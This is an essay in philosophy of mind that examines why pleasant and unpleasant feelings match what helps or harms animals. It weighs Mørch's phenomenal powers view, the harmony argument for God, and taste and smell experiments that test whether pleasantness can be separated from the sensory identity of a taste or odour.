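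Robinson is right about the evidence, but the argument still fails. He writes that physicalism and natural selection together predict the match, but later allows that physicalism may not be able to explain it. These claims are consistent only if he assumes in the first that pleasure attracts.

### Identities that could not have been otherwise

Physicalists can reply that their view has an advantage, because identities, such as water being H₂O, are necessary and need no explanation. If pleasure is the brain state that makes animals eat, hedonic inversion is impossible and there is no coincidence to explain.

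According to Mørch, Corabi answers that we judge a theory by whether it would have led us to expect the evidence. A necessary truth that nobody could have known in advance doesn't lead anyone to expect anything. Mørch gives the example of a theory that everything that happens is necessary. If it were true, last week's winning lottery numbers could not have been different, but the theory would not have helped anyone choose them, so the draw is no evidence for it. Mørch also points out that dualists could say their psychophysical laws are necessary, which would remove the physicalist's advantage.

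This seems right as an answer to the claim that the match supports physicalism, but it doesn't show that physicalism is false, since physicalists may have other reasons for their view. According to *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, a 2013 paper on whether the correlation between mind and brain supports identifying them, physicalists face a dilemma. If the correlation is trivial, it needs no explanation and can't support an identity. If it does need explaining, the identities become brute facts, like the dualist's laws. The paper allows that physicalists can instead argue for the identities from the premise that mental events have physical effects, which is what James was trying to prove.

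One kind of physicalism does predict the match. Analytic functionalists think that "pleasure" means, in part, a state that makes an animal continue what it is doing. If so, anyone who understands the word and knows about natural selection could work out that useful things will mostly feel pleasant.

Mørch accepts this but thinks it would be odd to use the match as evidence for analytic functionalism, because if the meaning of the word settled the question, people who understood it would not find the match puzzling. But puzzlement is not a reliable guide, because people can understand every term in a mathematical statement without seeing that it is true. Mørch grants this for complicated mathematics but doubts that a simple truth about pleasure could be so hard to see. The dispute then depends again on whether we can really imagine someone who keeps eating sugar while finding it revolting.

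Mørch's own solution is that feelings make animals act as they do because of how they feel.

### One chance in 1,594,323

The match between feeling and fitness might just be luck. Some physicists explain why the constants of nature seem to have the values life needs by proposing that there are many universes, and that living things can only find themselves in one that suits life. Mørch notes that this reasoning can't explain the match, because animals with badly matched feelings could still survive as long as they behaved sensibly. Animals that found breathing agonizing, for example, could live if they kept breathing, so living things could also find themselves in a universe without the match.

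Zietsch, who explains the match by learning in early life, argues that luck is extremely unlikely. He lists thirteen situations that would have affected our ancestors' survival and reproduction, including touching a hotplate, smelling something noxious, hearing unexplained sounds in the dark and eating an energy-rich meal. He supposes that each could have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral with equal probability. The chance of all thirteen feeling the way they should is then

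(1/3)¹³ = 1/1,594,323

Zietsch calls this "a crude illustration", and one problem is that he chose thirteen examples that all fit the match. A fairer list would include exceptions such as drunkenness. Suppose the list had twenty situations and thirteen fitted. With the same one-in-three chance for each, thirteen or more would fit by chance in about one list in 270. That would still be surprising, but much less so than thirteen out of thirteen.

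The calculation also treats each pairing as independent of the others. But if one law ties pleasure to whatever makes animals approach and another ties displeasure to whatever makes them avoid, these two laws fix all thirteen pairings, because natural selection makes animals approach meals and avoid hotplates. Approach could have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, and so could avoidance, which gives nine combinations. If all nine are equally likely, the chance of getting the one we have is 1/9, however many examples anyone adds to the list.

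Mørch's estimate is similar. She thinks that without a law or identity to favour one pattern, the match is no more likely than its exact reverse, and that other patterns are possible, such as pleasure going with harmful things and displeasure with neutral ones. The chance of some pattern other than ours is therefore more than 0.5, and perhaps far more. If there are nine equally likely combinations, it is 8/9, or about 0.89.

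Which figure is closer depends on how the laws work. If they attach a feeling to the general role of making an animal approach or avoid something, the individual pairings depend on one another, and 1/9 is reasonable. If they attach a separate feeling to each kind of brain state, such as the one produced by hunger and the one produced by a burn, the pairings are closer to independent. Four independent pairings would give 1/81, and thirteen would give Zietsch's figure. People can trade foods, warmth and rest off against one another, as in Cabanac's experiments, which suggests that the brain handles them with a common system. This makes a few general laws more plausible than many separate ones, but doesn't prove that the laws are general.

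The difference between these estimates affects how strongly the match supports a theory that explains it. Compared with a theory that left the match to luck, one that made it certain would become more plausible by a factor of nine on the lower estimate and about 1.6 million on Zietsch's. If the true factor is nearer nine, a theory that was initially much less plausible than its rivals would remain so even if it explained the match perfectly.

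## Whether feelings have built-in powers or the laws have a purpose

Physicalism, interactionism and epiphenomenalism don't by themselves predict that sugar will taste good and rot will smell foul. They need an added claim about which feeling goes with approach and which with avoidance. Mørch argues that this claim is unnecessary because the feelings themselves determine which behaviour they go with. Other philosophers think a law of nature determines this, and that God or some purpose in the universe explains why the law is as it is.

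### Feelings that act through how they feel

On Mørch's phenomenal powers view, feelings have their effects because of how they feel. A foul smell makes people try to avoid it because it is foul, and a pleasant taste makes them try to get more of it because it is pleasant.

Mørch thinks that a feeling as unpleasant as disgust, if it acts through how it feels, could only ever push someone away. Other motives can outweigh the push, as when a person puts up with the sting of cleaning a cut to prevent an infection. On the usual ideas about causes, disgust could have led to eating instead. David Hume thought that a cause is just something its effect regularly follows, so eager eating might have followed disgust. Others think that separate laws of nature connect causes to their effects, so a different law could have connected disgust to eating.

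Mørch supports the view with an imaginary case. Maya was born unable to feel pain and has grown up in isolation. She knows that pain is an experience that goes with certain states of the body, but she doesn't know that people avoid it. Doctors cure her, and then she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know at once that this feeling will make anyone who has it try to get rid of it. She wouldn't have to generalise from watching people recoil several times, the way she would have to generalise from repeated observation to learn that magnets attract nails.

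If pain made people recoil only through an outside law, Maya could not predict this from the feeling alone. Her prediction makes sense only if she assumes that pain acts through how it feels. Mørch adds that someone who knew only that pain is whatever makes people recoil could not work out what it feels like. Mørch concludes that pain must be more than a tendency to cause avoidance, though functionalists would disagree.

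Natural selection can then explain the match between feeling and fitness as James thought it did, by removing animals that enjoy harmful things. The view needs no added law that pleasure causes approach, since anyone who has felt pleasure already knows what it would make them do. One general principle replaces a list of laws or identities and leaves no further question about why pleasure attracts. If the view is right, the match is close to certain, whereas the calculation with nine equally likely combinations put its probability at one in nine.

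The view explains why sensations feel good or bad better than it explains their particular qualities. The pleasantness of sugar's taste would make people seek it, but the view doesn't explain why that pleasant taste is sweetness rather than some other taste. Mørch leaves open whether neutral sensations, such as those of colour, also have powers, perhaps ones too weak to notice.

### Learned fears, bitten cheeks and rewired brains

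Zietsch doubts that Maya's case shows anything about pain itself. The nail makes us think of a hole in the foot, so we may be recoiling from the injury rather than the pain. The same could happen without the nail, because we have associated pain with injury since before we can remember, and we can't unlearn this by being told that Maya never learned it.

Mørch replies that other deep expectations don't make the alternatives unimaginable. We expect one object to move another only by touching it, yet we can imagine it acting from a distance. If learning had made pain and avoidance inseparable in our minds, we should find hedonic inversion unimaginable, but people imagine it easily when they suppose that pain works through an outside law. This is a good reply to the claim that habit explains everything, but it still relies on what people can imagine. The nearest real case to Maya came in 2015,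 when John Wood and colleagues gave naloxone, which blocks the body's own opioids, to a woman born unable to feel pain, and she then felt pain from a laser. The researchers were studying the cause of her condition, not what she could predict from the feeling.

Zietsch also offers himself as a counterexample. He often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, and he keeps liking it until he is close to damaging the tissue. Paul Rozin and colleagues call the enjoyment of unpleasant but safe sensations, such as this one or the burn of chilli, "benign masochism". Mørch suggests that masochists put up with pain for the sake of some accompanying pleasure, but Zietsch reports liking the pain itself, with no second sensation.

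A better reply is that mild pain need not be unpleasant. Mørch uses "pain" for experiences that clearly feel bad, and Zietsch's cheek doesn't feel bad until he bites harder. Zietsch warns that if "pain" means a feeling that people avoid, the view becomes true by definition and explains nothing. Mørch can avoid this by identifying unpleasantness by how it feels, as Maya does. The view then covers only unpleasantness, not sharpness, bitterness or burning, which people can enjoy.

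Zietsch next asks what pain is supposed to make inevitable. A person with a headache can take a painkiller, drink water or think about something else. Someone with a hand under hot water can move the hand or turn off the tap. Pain can't force people to do all these things, since some exclude others, or any particular one, since turning off a tap does nothing for a stubbed toe. But Mørch claims only that pain makes people *try* to avoid it. Pain could fix that aim while beliefs and circumstances determine the means, just as water on a hillside has to run downhill but the ground determines its route. A creature that feels pain but is too simple to have aims is a harder case. Mørch would have to say either that its squirming counts as trying or that its pain lacks this power.

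Zietsch's last objection is that pain and attempts to avoid it depend largely on different brain regions, so a surgeon could in principle rewire the connections and make pain lead to some other action. Mørch has told Zietsch that this is impossible, but Zietsch sees no reason to believe that. He compares pain to the taste of raw tomato, which he finds repulsive and can hardly imagine wanting, though he accepts that with different wiring he might love the same taste.

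The tomato example doesn't clearly help him. If he came to love raw tomato, it might taste as sharp and watery as before, but it would no longer taste repulsive. The rewiring would have changed the very feeling that Mørch thinks makes people avoid things. Mørch must therefore hold that nobody could cut the brain's link between unpleasantness and the urge to avoid it without also removing the unpleasantness. The thought experiment about Maya can't establish that.

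### Pain that does not bother the patient

In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows a stroke or other brain damage, patients say they feel pain but don't mind it and make no effort to avoid it. Zietsch takes this as evidence that the sensation of pain is separate from its badness. On his account, the brain interprets a sensation as bad, and it can interpret the same sensation differently. For instance, a sharp pressure on the palm hardly matters to us, but the same sensation in the eyeball would be alarming.

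Mørch accepts that asymbolia would count strongly against the phenomenal powers view if asymbolic pain felt exactly like ordinary pain. But Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who argued that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, both of which people feel. On this account, patients with asymbolia have only the sensory part, so their pain feels different from ours.

Grahek's evidence includes the opposite condition, which Markus Ploner and colleagues described in 1999 in a man who had lost normal sensation in his left hand after a stroke. When they applied a painful laser to the hand, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder and wanted to avoid it. He couldn't say whether it was hot, sharp or burning, and he rejected all the words for pain that the researchers offered. On Mørch's view, we would expect this if the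 unpleasantness of pain makes people avoid it, although this is only one patient.

Zietsch agrees with Mørch that interpreting a sensation as bad changes the whole experience, so he too thinks the patient with asymbolia has a different experience from ours. But Mørch thinks the unpleasant feeling causes the avoidance, while Zietsch thinks learning causes both the avoidance and the interpretation of the sensation as bad. Cases of asymbolia can't settle this, because damage that removed the interpretation would remove the unpleasant feeling as well.

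### From trying to moving

The phenomenal powers view links feelings to what we try to do, but natural selection acts on what our bodies do. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Dustin Crummett and Brian Cutter accept that it is hard to imagine pain making someone try to prolong it. But they find it easy to imagine pain having strange physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world or deflecting particles in the brain in ways that don't help the person escape.

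To predict the match between how things feel and whether they help an animal survive, Mørch has to assume that attempts usually succeed. If trying to avoid a food made an animal's body eat it, animals that found sugar revolting would eat it and thrive, so selection would spread a hatred of sugar. Mørch suggests that selection might also explain why attempts succeed, by favouring animals whose attempts do. But the sugar-hating animals would survive just as well, because selection favours eating sugar however the animal comes to do it. Mørch also replies that every theory has to assume that attempts usually succeed. That is fair as a comparison between theories, but it leaves one link between mind and body unexplained.

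The view is also hard to combine with physicalism. Maya learns from one pain what pain will make her do, but she couldn't learn how fast heavy objects fall by lifting one. Mørch infers that physics doesn't reveal connections like the one between pain and its effects, so physics may be unable to fully describe a feeling with such powers. Interactionists can accept that, but they then have to explain how feelings move bodies whose movements already seem to have physical causes.

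Mørch's preferred solution to this problem is Russellian monism, an idea that goes back to Bertrand Russell. On this view, physics describes what matter does, and consciousness, or something like it, is what matter is in itself. A feeling could then move a body without interfering with physics, because its push would be the inner nature of a physical process. Supporters still have to explain how the simple inner natures of particles add up to a person's experience of a smell.

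### Harmony as evidence for God

Crummett and Cutter think the match between feeling and fitness is part of a larger pattern they call psychophysical harmony. Pain gives people a reason to avoid its cause, and they do. Seeing a ball gives people a reason to believe that something round is there, and they curve their hands to catch it. People's reports also match their experiences. Most would say that lemon tastes more like lime than like honey, and it does.

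They use two imaginary machines to show why the match between reports and feelings needs explaining. Both machines print words and make sounds. The first makes a crunching noise whenever it prints "HIGH", and a common cause explains why the two occur together. The second makes a high-pitched noise whenever it prints "HIGH", a loud one with "LOUD" and a rising one with "RISING". A common cause would explain why each sound goes with its word, but not why the words describe the sounds. In the same way, saying that the brain produces both the taste of lemon and the remark about it doesn't explain why the remark is true. If the laws of nature had attached the same buzzing noise to every brain state, the brain would still have produced the same remark about lemon and lime, but the remark would have been false.

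They also claim that biology presupposes harmony and does not explain it. Selection can make rot, instead of fruit, trigger the state that makes people leave, but it can't make that state feel bad. Biologists who say that rot smells foul because foul smells kept our ancestors away from it take for granted that foul smells make people stay away.

Cutter and Crummett think God would explain the link. They argue that a good God would have reason to create beings who can respond sensibly to what they feel, and would choose laws that allow it. They see no reason to expect such laws without God or some other purpose, and they think laws that gave every brain state the same buzzing sensation would be simpler.

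But if pleasure is identical to a brain state, then not even God could have made it a different brain state, and God wouldn't explain the fit. They answer with an analogy. A visitor to an island is fairly sure that nobody could move its boulders, then finds them standing in a circle like Stonehenge. The visitor should conclude that people had been there and could move them. In the same way, they think, this harmony should make people more confident both that God exists and that God could choose which feelings go with which brain states.

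### What the numbers depend on

Cutter and Crummett illustrate the strength of the evidence with some made-up figures. Suppose that God is one tenth as likely to exist as not, before we consider harmony, and that harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists. Then

new odds = 1/10 × 50 = 5

so God's existence becomes five times as likely as not, a probability of about 83 per cent. They call the figure of 50 very conservative. Different figures give very different results.

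| Odds of God before considering harmony | How many times likelier harmony is if God exists | New odds | Probability of God |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 50 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 50 | 1 to 20 | 5% |

The figure of 9 assumes that the nine combinations of feeling with approach and avoidance are equally likely without God, and that God would certainly choose ours. If God would choose ours only half the time, the figure is 4.5. Cutter and Crummett could fairly reply that these combinations cover only pleasure and displeasure, and that the fit of perceptions and reports makes harmony without God much less likely.

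Starting probabilities matter just as much. Cutter and Crummett quote Pautz, who finds the fit deeply troubling but doubts that it supports God, since God's starting probability may be extremely low. He asks why we shouldn't believe in a God whose main aim was to make cheese, given how much cheese there is. Cutter and Crummett reply that a God with unlimited knowledge, power and goodness is a simple idea, and that such a God would know what is worth making and so want to make it, whereas a love of cheese alone would be arbitrary. They agree that predicting the evidence isn't enough. The hypothesis of a God whose favourite pattern is the exact arrangement of the stars predicts that arrangement perfectly, but its starting probability is almost zero because so many other patterns could have been the favourite.

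The figure of 50 also depends on an assumption about the mind. Analytic functionalists think "pleasure" means, in part, a state that makes an animal continue what it is doing. If they are right, harmony between pleasure and approach is guaranteed with or without God. Suppose someone gives this view a one-in-ten chance of being true if there is no God. Then the harmony of pleasure and pain has a probability of at least 0.1 without God, so it can be at most ten times as likely with God, and odds of 1 to 10 for God can't rise above even. A figure of 50 requires giving the view a chance of no more than one in fifty if there is no God.

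Cutter and Crummett assume from the start that this kind of physicalism is false, and most philosophers agree that it is. In the blog post *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*, Montesinos, Lawal and colleagues object that the argument therefore has no force for anyone who accepts this kind of physicalism, and that popular accounts tend to leave this out.

Some supporters put the argument differently. *Bernáth's Theistic Arguments* (Békefi 2025) reports that the Hungarian philosopher László Bernáth rejects the Bayesian approach in general and instead weighs the advantages and disadvantages of rival theories. *The Psychophysical Harmony Argument* (2026), an article in the Iranian journal *Qabasat*, aims to show that the conclusion is certain, not just probable. By the formula above, anyone who starts out unsure could become certain only if harmony had no chance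 of occurring without God, which is hard to defend because luck could have produced it.

### Purpose without a traditional God

The philosopher Philip Goff accepts that the fit between experience and behaviour needs explaining but doesn't think it points to the traditional God. He began with thoughts, asking why a person who reaches for a beer also has a conscious desire for one. He considered three answers: divine intervention, laws of nature that aim at what is valuable, and a basic capacity in conscious beings to respond to reasons. In his 2023 book *Why? The Purpose of the Universe*, he argues that the universe has a purpose but that the amount of suffering in it counts against a perfectly good and all-powerful creator. He has defended the possibility that the universe is itself a conscious agent. Cawdron's *Cosmopsychism and the problem of evil* discusses Goff's claim that this universe-sized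 mind is a serious rival to the God of the Abrahamic religions.

The philosopher Bradford Saad suggests a basic purposive law by which an experience causes whatever physical response it gives the most reason for. The smell of rot gives a person reason to move away, so under this law it causes them to move away. Cutter and Crummett point out that the law could also run in the other direction. A brain state that makes a person move away would then produce the experience that best justifies moving away, which is a foul one.

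This reversed law would fit well with the evolutionary account. Selection would determine which foods make people move away, the law would make those foods smell foul, and physics would stay as it is. The law would not explain why rotten eggs smell eggy rather than like sour milk, since either smell would give people just as much reason to move away.

Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, finds problems with the kind of purposive law he proposes. If experiences alter what bodies do, they break the laws of physics as we know them. No other basic law that physicists have found seems to aim at anything. And most of the vast number of possible laws would not produce harmony, so people can ask why we have one that does. Answering that a designer preferred it turns the proposal back into an argument for a designer.

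He therefore looks for a way to make harmony less surprising without explaining it, just as a lottery win is less puzzling when many people bought tickets. If panpsychism is true, and consciousness exists throughout nature, in things such as particles, rocks or stars, most experiences probably have no fitting response, and the harmonious ones are a lucky few. Different laws might govern different kinds of thing, so at least one kind would probably have experiences that fit its responses.

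Selling many lottery tickets makes it unsurprising that somebody wins, but it doesn't make it unsurprising that a particular person does. Similarly, we would still want to know why animals, and not stars, ended up with the well-matched law. The fact that a rock can't ask this question doesn't answer it, because an animal that felt agony when it breathed could ask it as well as we can.

In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks a further question of all these views, which is why the laws that link matter to experience fit the matter that exists. If a law gave experiences only to a kind of structure that never formed, nothing would be conscious, however well the law matched feelings to actions. Schmid finds that the usual explanations of harmony can be adapted to this problem, but several then face new difficulties. For example, a purposive law linking brains to suitable feelings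 would not by itself ensure that brains existed.

### How bad, how well matched and who designed the designer

Cutter and Crummett say that the fit between pain and avoidance is lucky because pain is bad in itself. One reply is that pain is bad only because people dislike it and try to escape it. Any feeling that went with avoidance would then be bad, so there would be no coincidence to explain.

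They answer that if dislike is itself a feeling, we still have to explain why felt dislike goes with avoidance. If dislike is only behaviour, the reply implausibly implies that a mind without a body could not dislike an experience exactly like that of someone being tortured for an hour. Such a mind can't flinch or scream, but its hour seems just as bad. This is persuasive about severe pain, though a functionalist will deny that a mind with none of the usual causes and effects could have that experience at all. The reply also doesn't address reports, since "lemon tastes more like lime than like honey" can be true or false whether or not any taste is good or bad.

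Montesinos and colleagues argue that the world tends toward harmony but contains a good deal of disharmony. People with addictions often keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy, and some amputees feel agonising cramp in a missing hand, which they cannot move to relieve the pain. Cutter and Crummett claim only that this much harmony would be surprising without a designer, so their argument doesn't depend on perfect harmony. But the exceptions matter when choosing between a perfect God and an imperfect purpose. If both predicted harmony equally well, harmony would leave their relative odds unchanged. Montesinos and colleagues think the mixture we find is more likely given an imperfect purpose, and if so, it shifts the odds away from God.

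A designer also has a mind, and it can design something only if its thoughts, wishes and actions fit together. Montesinos and colleagues call this the revenge problem. Cutter and Crummett's reply to Pautz assumes such a fit, since they find it natural that God, knowing what is good, would be moved to bring it about. An atheist can ask why it isn't just as natural for creatures in pain to be moved to escape it, which is close to Mørch's view. Cutter and Crummett's best answer is that Mørch's view explains only why creatures try to escape, and that something must still connect the attempt to the movement of a body. God needs no further connection, because an all-powerful being's attempts succeed by definition.

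## Whether pleasantness can be separated from the taste or smell

Someone who eats a ripe banana tastes something sweet and enjoys it. The sweetness and the enjoyment may be two things that happen together, or the enjoyment may be part of what makes the taste sweet.

If pleasantness is separate from taste, natural selection could have attached it to any taste, so selection would explain at most why sugar is pleasant, not why it is sweet. If pleasantness is part of sweetness, sugar would taste different to someone who disliked its taste, and explaining why sugar is pleasant would explain part of why it tastes the way it does.

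Dennett needs something like the second view, because he thinks sweetness is nothing more than our reactions to sugar, and liking sugar is one of the main reactions. Mørch's view works best if pleasantness is separate enough that a sweet taste, a warm bath and a floral smell can all share it, because one principle about pleasantness is supposed to cover them all.

In everyday life, pleasantness seems separable from taste. Hunger changes how much people enjoy sugar, but a person who is full still calls a dessert sweet. Researchers have tested this more carefully by changing how much animals or people like something and then checking whether they still recognise it.

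### Mice that recognise sweetness without seeking it

Zuker's laboratory followed its work on the taste cortex by tracing the nerve fibres that run from the cortex's sweet and bitter fields to the amygdala in mice. In *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018) reported that fibres from the two fields ended mostly in different parts of the amygdala.

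Mice licked more at plain water when light was shone on the ends of the sweet fibres (24 mice), and licked less when it was shone on the ends of the bitter fibres (21 mice). The light could also outweigh a real taste. With light on the bitter fibres, six mice licked at a sweetener as little as they did at quinine, and with light on the sweet fibres, twelve mice licked at quinine about as much as at water.

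The researchers then silenced the amygdala with drugs. Light on the sweet field of the cortex no longer made mice lick more, and light on the bitter field no longer deterred them. The mice also lost most of their preference for a real sweetener and aversion to quinine. Wang and colleagues suggest that the brainstem produced the small reactions that remained, as it did in Grill and Norgren's rats.

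The researchers had trained these mice beforehand to report what they were tasting, to test whether they could still identify it. In one task, a mouse had half a second to lick a drop from a middle spout. It then earned water by going left if the drop was sweet and right if it was bitter or plain. After 20 to 30 sessions, the mice chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, even with a sweetener and a bitter compound that they had not tasted in training. Four of them did just as well with the amygdala silenced, and they also went left when the drop was plain water and the researchers shone light on the sweet cortex.

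In a second task, eight mice had to lick for bitter and hold back for sweet, the opposite of what mice naturally do. Silencing the amygdala had no significant effect on their accuracy, although the same animals had lost most of their liking for sweet and dislike of bitter. Peng and colleagues had already found that silencing the sweet cortex does stop mice from identifying sweetness.

In these mice, the valence of sweetness changed, apparently without changing its sensory identity. They had learned to recognise sweetness while they liked it, and they still recognised it when it no longer attracted them. This would be surprising if sweetness without its appeal were a completely different taste.

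The tasks could have missed a smaller change, however, because they allowed only two answers. If the sweetener had tasted slightly different, but closer to its original taste than to quinine or water, the mice would still have gone left. The tests also measured only behavior, so a mouse with a silenced amygdala may feel no pleasure or may feel pleasure without any urge to lick.

The brain also separates the identity of a taste from its pleasantness less cleanly than these results suggest. Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues report in *Perturbation of amygdala-cortical projections reduces ensemble coherence of palatability coding in gustatory cortex* that the taste cortex carries signals about how palatable a taste is, and that interfering with its connections to the amygdala makes those signals less coherent.

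*From perception to valence* describes a similar experiment on fruit flies. Flies normally eat more when researchers activate their sweet-sensing neurons, but not when the researchers also silence a pair of neurons further along the pathway. The flies with silenced neurons still chose sugar over plain agar, a tasteless jelly, and the researchers took this as evidence that they could identify sweetness. But a fly that likes sugar would also choose it. The mouse experiment is stronger because the mice had to do something that liking alone would not have led them to do.

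### One odour with two names

People can say how something smells to them as well as react to it. In *Cognitive Modulation of Olfactory Processing* (de Araujo, Rolls and colleagues, 2005), twelve men in a brain scanner smelled isovaleric acid mixed with cheddar flavouring while a screen showed either "cheddar cheese" or "body odor". They then rated the smell from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

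| What the men smelled | Words on the screen | Average pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Isovaleric acid with cheddar flavouring | Cheddar cheese | −0.10 |
| Isovaleric acid with cheddar flavouring | Body odor | −0.86 |
| Clean air | Cheddar cheese | 0.02 |
| Clean air | Body odor | −0.40 |
| Octanol | Burned plastic | −0.49 |

The men rated the same molecules as nearly neutral under one label and worse than "burned plastic" under the other. The labels did not significantly change how strong the odour seemed. They shifted the pleasantness ratings by 0.76 for the odour and 0.42 for clean air, so part of the effect may have come from the words alone. The men may have imagined a smell, or given the rating that the word suggested.

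But de Araujo and colleagues think the experience itself became more or less pleasant. Their evidence is that activity in a region around the orbitofrontal cortex, which responds to pleasant smells, rose and fell with the ratings. Their interpretation is reasonable, though thinking about cheese might produce similar activity.

The men rated only pleasantness and strength, so the experiment can't show whether the odour also took on a different character. *Odor quality profile is partially influenced by verbal cues* (Bae, Yi and Moon, 2019) came closer to testing this by having 96 students rate how well 146 descriptions fitted the smell of isovaleric acid. One group saw the word "cheese", another saw "vomit" and the third saw a blank screen.

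The researchers picked out the quarter of the descriptions that the blank-screen group had rated highest, such as "sickening", "rancid" and "sweaty". These descriptions got about the same average rating in all three groups, but a much lower one when the smell was a different chemical, heptanol. The labels had more effect on descriptions that fitted the smell less well. Bae and colleagues conclude that an odour has a core quality that words hardly change.

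Averages can hide changes in particular descriptions, though. "Cheesy" ranked 17th for the unlabelled odour but third for the odour labelled "cheese", and "buttery" and "peanut butter" also moved into the top quarter. The label therefore seems to have changed the odour's sensory identity a little as well as its pleasantness. It may have drawn attention to one part of a complex smell, just as knowing that a cello is playing can help a listener pick it out of an orchestra. The test also can't completely separate identity from pleasantness, because a word like "sickening" describes both how a smell seems and how much someone dislikes it.

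### Coffee after an infection

Infections such as COVID-19 can damage the sense of smell, and some people who regain it develop parosmia, in which familiar smells become distorted and usually disgusting. Volpi, Hirata and colleagues (2026), in *High sulfur and nitrogen foods are the main triggers of parosmia*, surveyed 102 people with the condition. Onion was a trigger for 68 per cent of them, garlic for 63 per cent, and coffee and beef for about half.

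Parker, Kelly and Gane (2022), in *Insights into the molecular triggers of parosmia based on gas chromatography olfactometry*, looked for the molecules that trigger parosmia. They used a machine that separates the aroma of coffee into its compounds and delivers them to the nose one at a time. People without parosmia detected 37 compounds on average, while people with it detected about 20, of which only about six set off the distortion.

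The most common trigger was 2-furanmethanethiol, the coffee thiol also called furfurylthiol. Of the 29 people with parosmia, 24 detected it and 20 found it distorted. People without parosmia described it as smelling of coffee or popcorn, or as roasty or smoky. Those with parosmia tended to use words such as "disgusting" and "dirty", and often couldn't compare it to anything they had smelled before. Some called it "new coffee" or "trigger number 1". Four people with parosmia still found it toasty or biscuity, much as unaffected people did.

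In parosmia, then, a smell's pleasantness and its identity usually both change. Someone who had only stopped liking coffee would say that it still smelled of coffee. Only certain molecules caused the disgust. Beta-damascenone, for example, smelled jammy and fruity to everyone who detected it, with or without parosmia.

People with parosmia also often say that faeces smell less bad than before, or even like biscuits. Two researchers with the condition sniffed the separated compounds from a faecal sample and failed to detect indole and skatole, which a person with a normal sense of smell rated as close to the strongest smell imaginable. The smell was less foul to them because they could not detect its foulest components, so its identity and pleasantness changed together here too.

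These cases don't rule out valence changing alone. The infection damages neurons in the nose, so the brain receives a different signal from the start, whereas silencing the amygdala in mice left the earlier stages of taste intact. Parker and colleagues chose people for whom coffee was a trigger, so their figures don't show how common each kind of change is. *Experts’ content validation of the parosmia, phantosmia, and anosmia test (PARPHAIT)*, a study of a questionnaire for patients, treats pleasantness and quality as separate. It notes that some people may find a smell only more or less pleasant than before, while others find it different but no better or worse.

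### Two coffee tasters

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) imagined two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Chase and Sanborn, who both loved the company's coffee when they started but no longer like it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the way his brain handles their signals, and that he would still love the coffee if it tasted as it used to.

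Either man could be wrong about himself. The taste may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may be misremembering how good the coffee was, just as adults who visit their old school are surprised by how small the desks are. Or the taste and the standards may both have changed a little for each man.

Dennett accepts that tests could help. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he tasted a few minutes earlier, nobody should trust his comparison with a coffee he drank six years ago. A fault in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds would support his story.

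Methods like those of Parker and colleagues could provide such evidence, for example by showing that Sanborn no longer detects some of the compounds in coffee. If the mouse results carry over to people and Chase is right, his taste cortex should respond to coffee as it did six years ago, but his amygdala should respond less. Researchers would need recordings from that time to check this.

But Dennett argues that evidence of this kind can't settle the matter when the changes are small or when the brain has adapted. Suppose a surgeon crosses Chase's taste nerves so that sugar tastes salty. Over time Chase adjusts, until he calls sugar sweet again and behaves like everyone else. Sugar may taste sweet to him again, or it may still taste salty while his memory of sweetness has changed to match. Chase can't tell which, because he has to use that memory to compare the tastes. Dennett thinks that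 even a full description of the changes in his brain would fit both explanations, since nothing in it would mark the point at which the taste occurs.

The mouse experiment avoids part of this difficulty because the drugs acted and wore off too quickly for memories to change gradually. A similar test on Chase would use a drug that made him love the coffee again for an afternoon. If he said the flavour was the same before, during and after, slow changes in memory could not explain his answer, though the drug might have affected his memory too.

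No experiment could settle whether the dislike is part of the taste. Suppose researchers found that only Chase's amygdala had changed. Chase would say the taste had stayed the same, and his wife would disagree. In Dennett's story she tells him, "Once you add the dislike you change the experience!", and he decides she is right. Dennett takes such puzzles as a reason to give up the idea that a taste has a private quality apart from our reactions to it.

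A less drastic answer is that "the same taste" can mean either that the coffee has the same sensory identity, so that Chase recognises the flavour, or that the whole experience is the same, including how pleasant it is. Chase may be right in the first sense and his wife in the second. Dennett could correctly reply that recognising a flavour is itself a reaction, so Chase's recognition doesn't reveal a private quality underneath the reactions. But the mice show that recognition can survive when liking is gone, so a theory that identifies sweetness with our reactions has to allow that a taste can be recognisably sweet even when one of the main reactions is missing.

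### Whether pleasures feel alike

If a taste can stay recognisable while its pleasantness comes and goes, we should be able to say what pleasantness is. Aydede (2014), in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, divides the usual answers into two groups. Some philosophers think pleasantness is a felt quality or tone of the sensation. Others think a sensation is pleasant because the person has a certain attitude to it, such as wanting or liking it.

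The problem for the first group is that pleasant sensations seem to have no feeling in common, nor do unpleasant ones. Tasting a ripe strawberry doesn't feel much like having tense shoulders massaged, and the smell of rotten fish doesn't feel like the scrape of fingernails on a blackboard. This counts heavily against the philosopher G. E. Moore's early view that pleasure is the same definite feeling in every case.

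Even if we can't find a separate sensation of pleasantness, pleasantness could still be a tone that other sensations have. Shelly Kagan compares it to loudness. Birdsong, rain and a symphony sound very different, but we can rank them all by volume, and nobody expects loudness to be an extra sound alongside them. Likewise, pleasantness could be one way in which sensations vary.

The attitude theory avoids the problem by denying that pleasures need to feel alike. In Chris Heathwood's version, a sensation is pleasant at a given moment if and only if the person at that moment wants to be having it for its own sake. The theory explains why pleasant sensations always motivate us, and why pleasant and unpleasant are opposites, since wanting a sensation is the opposite of wanting to be without it.

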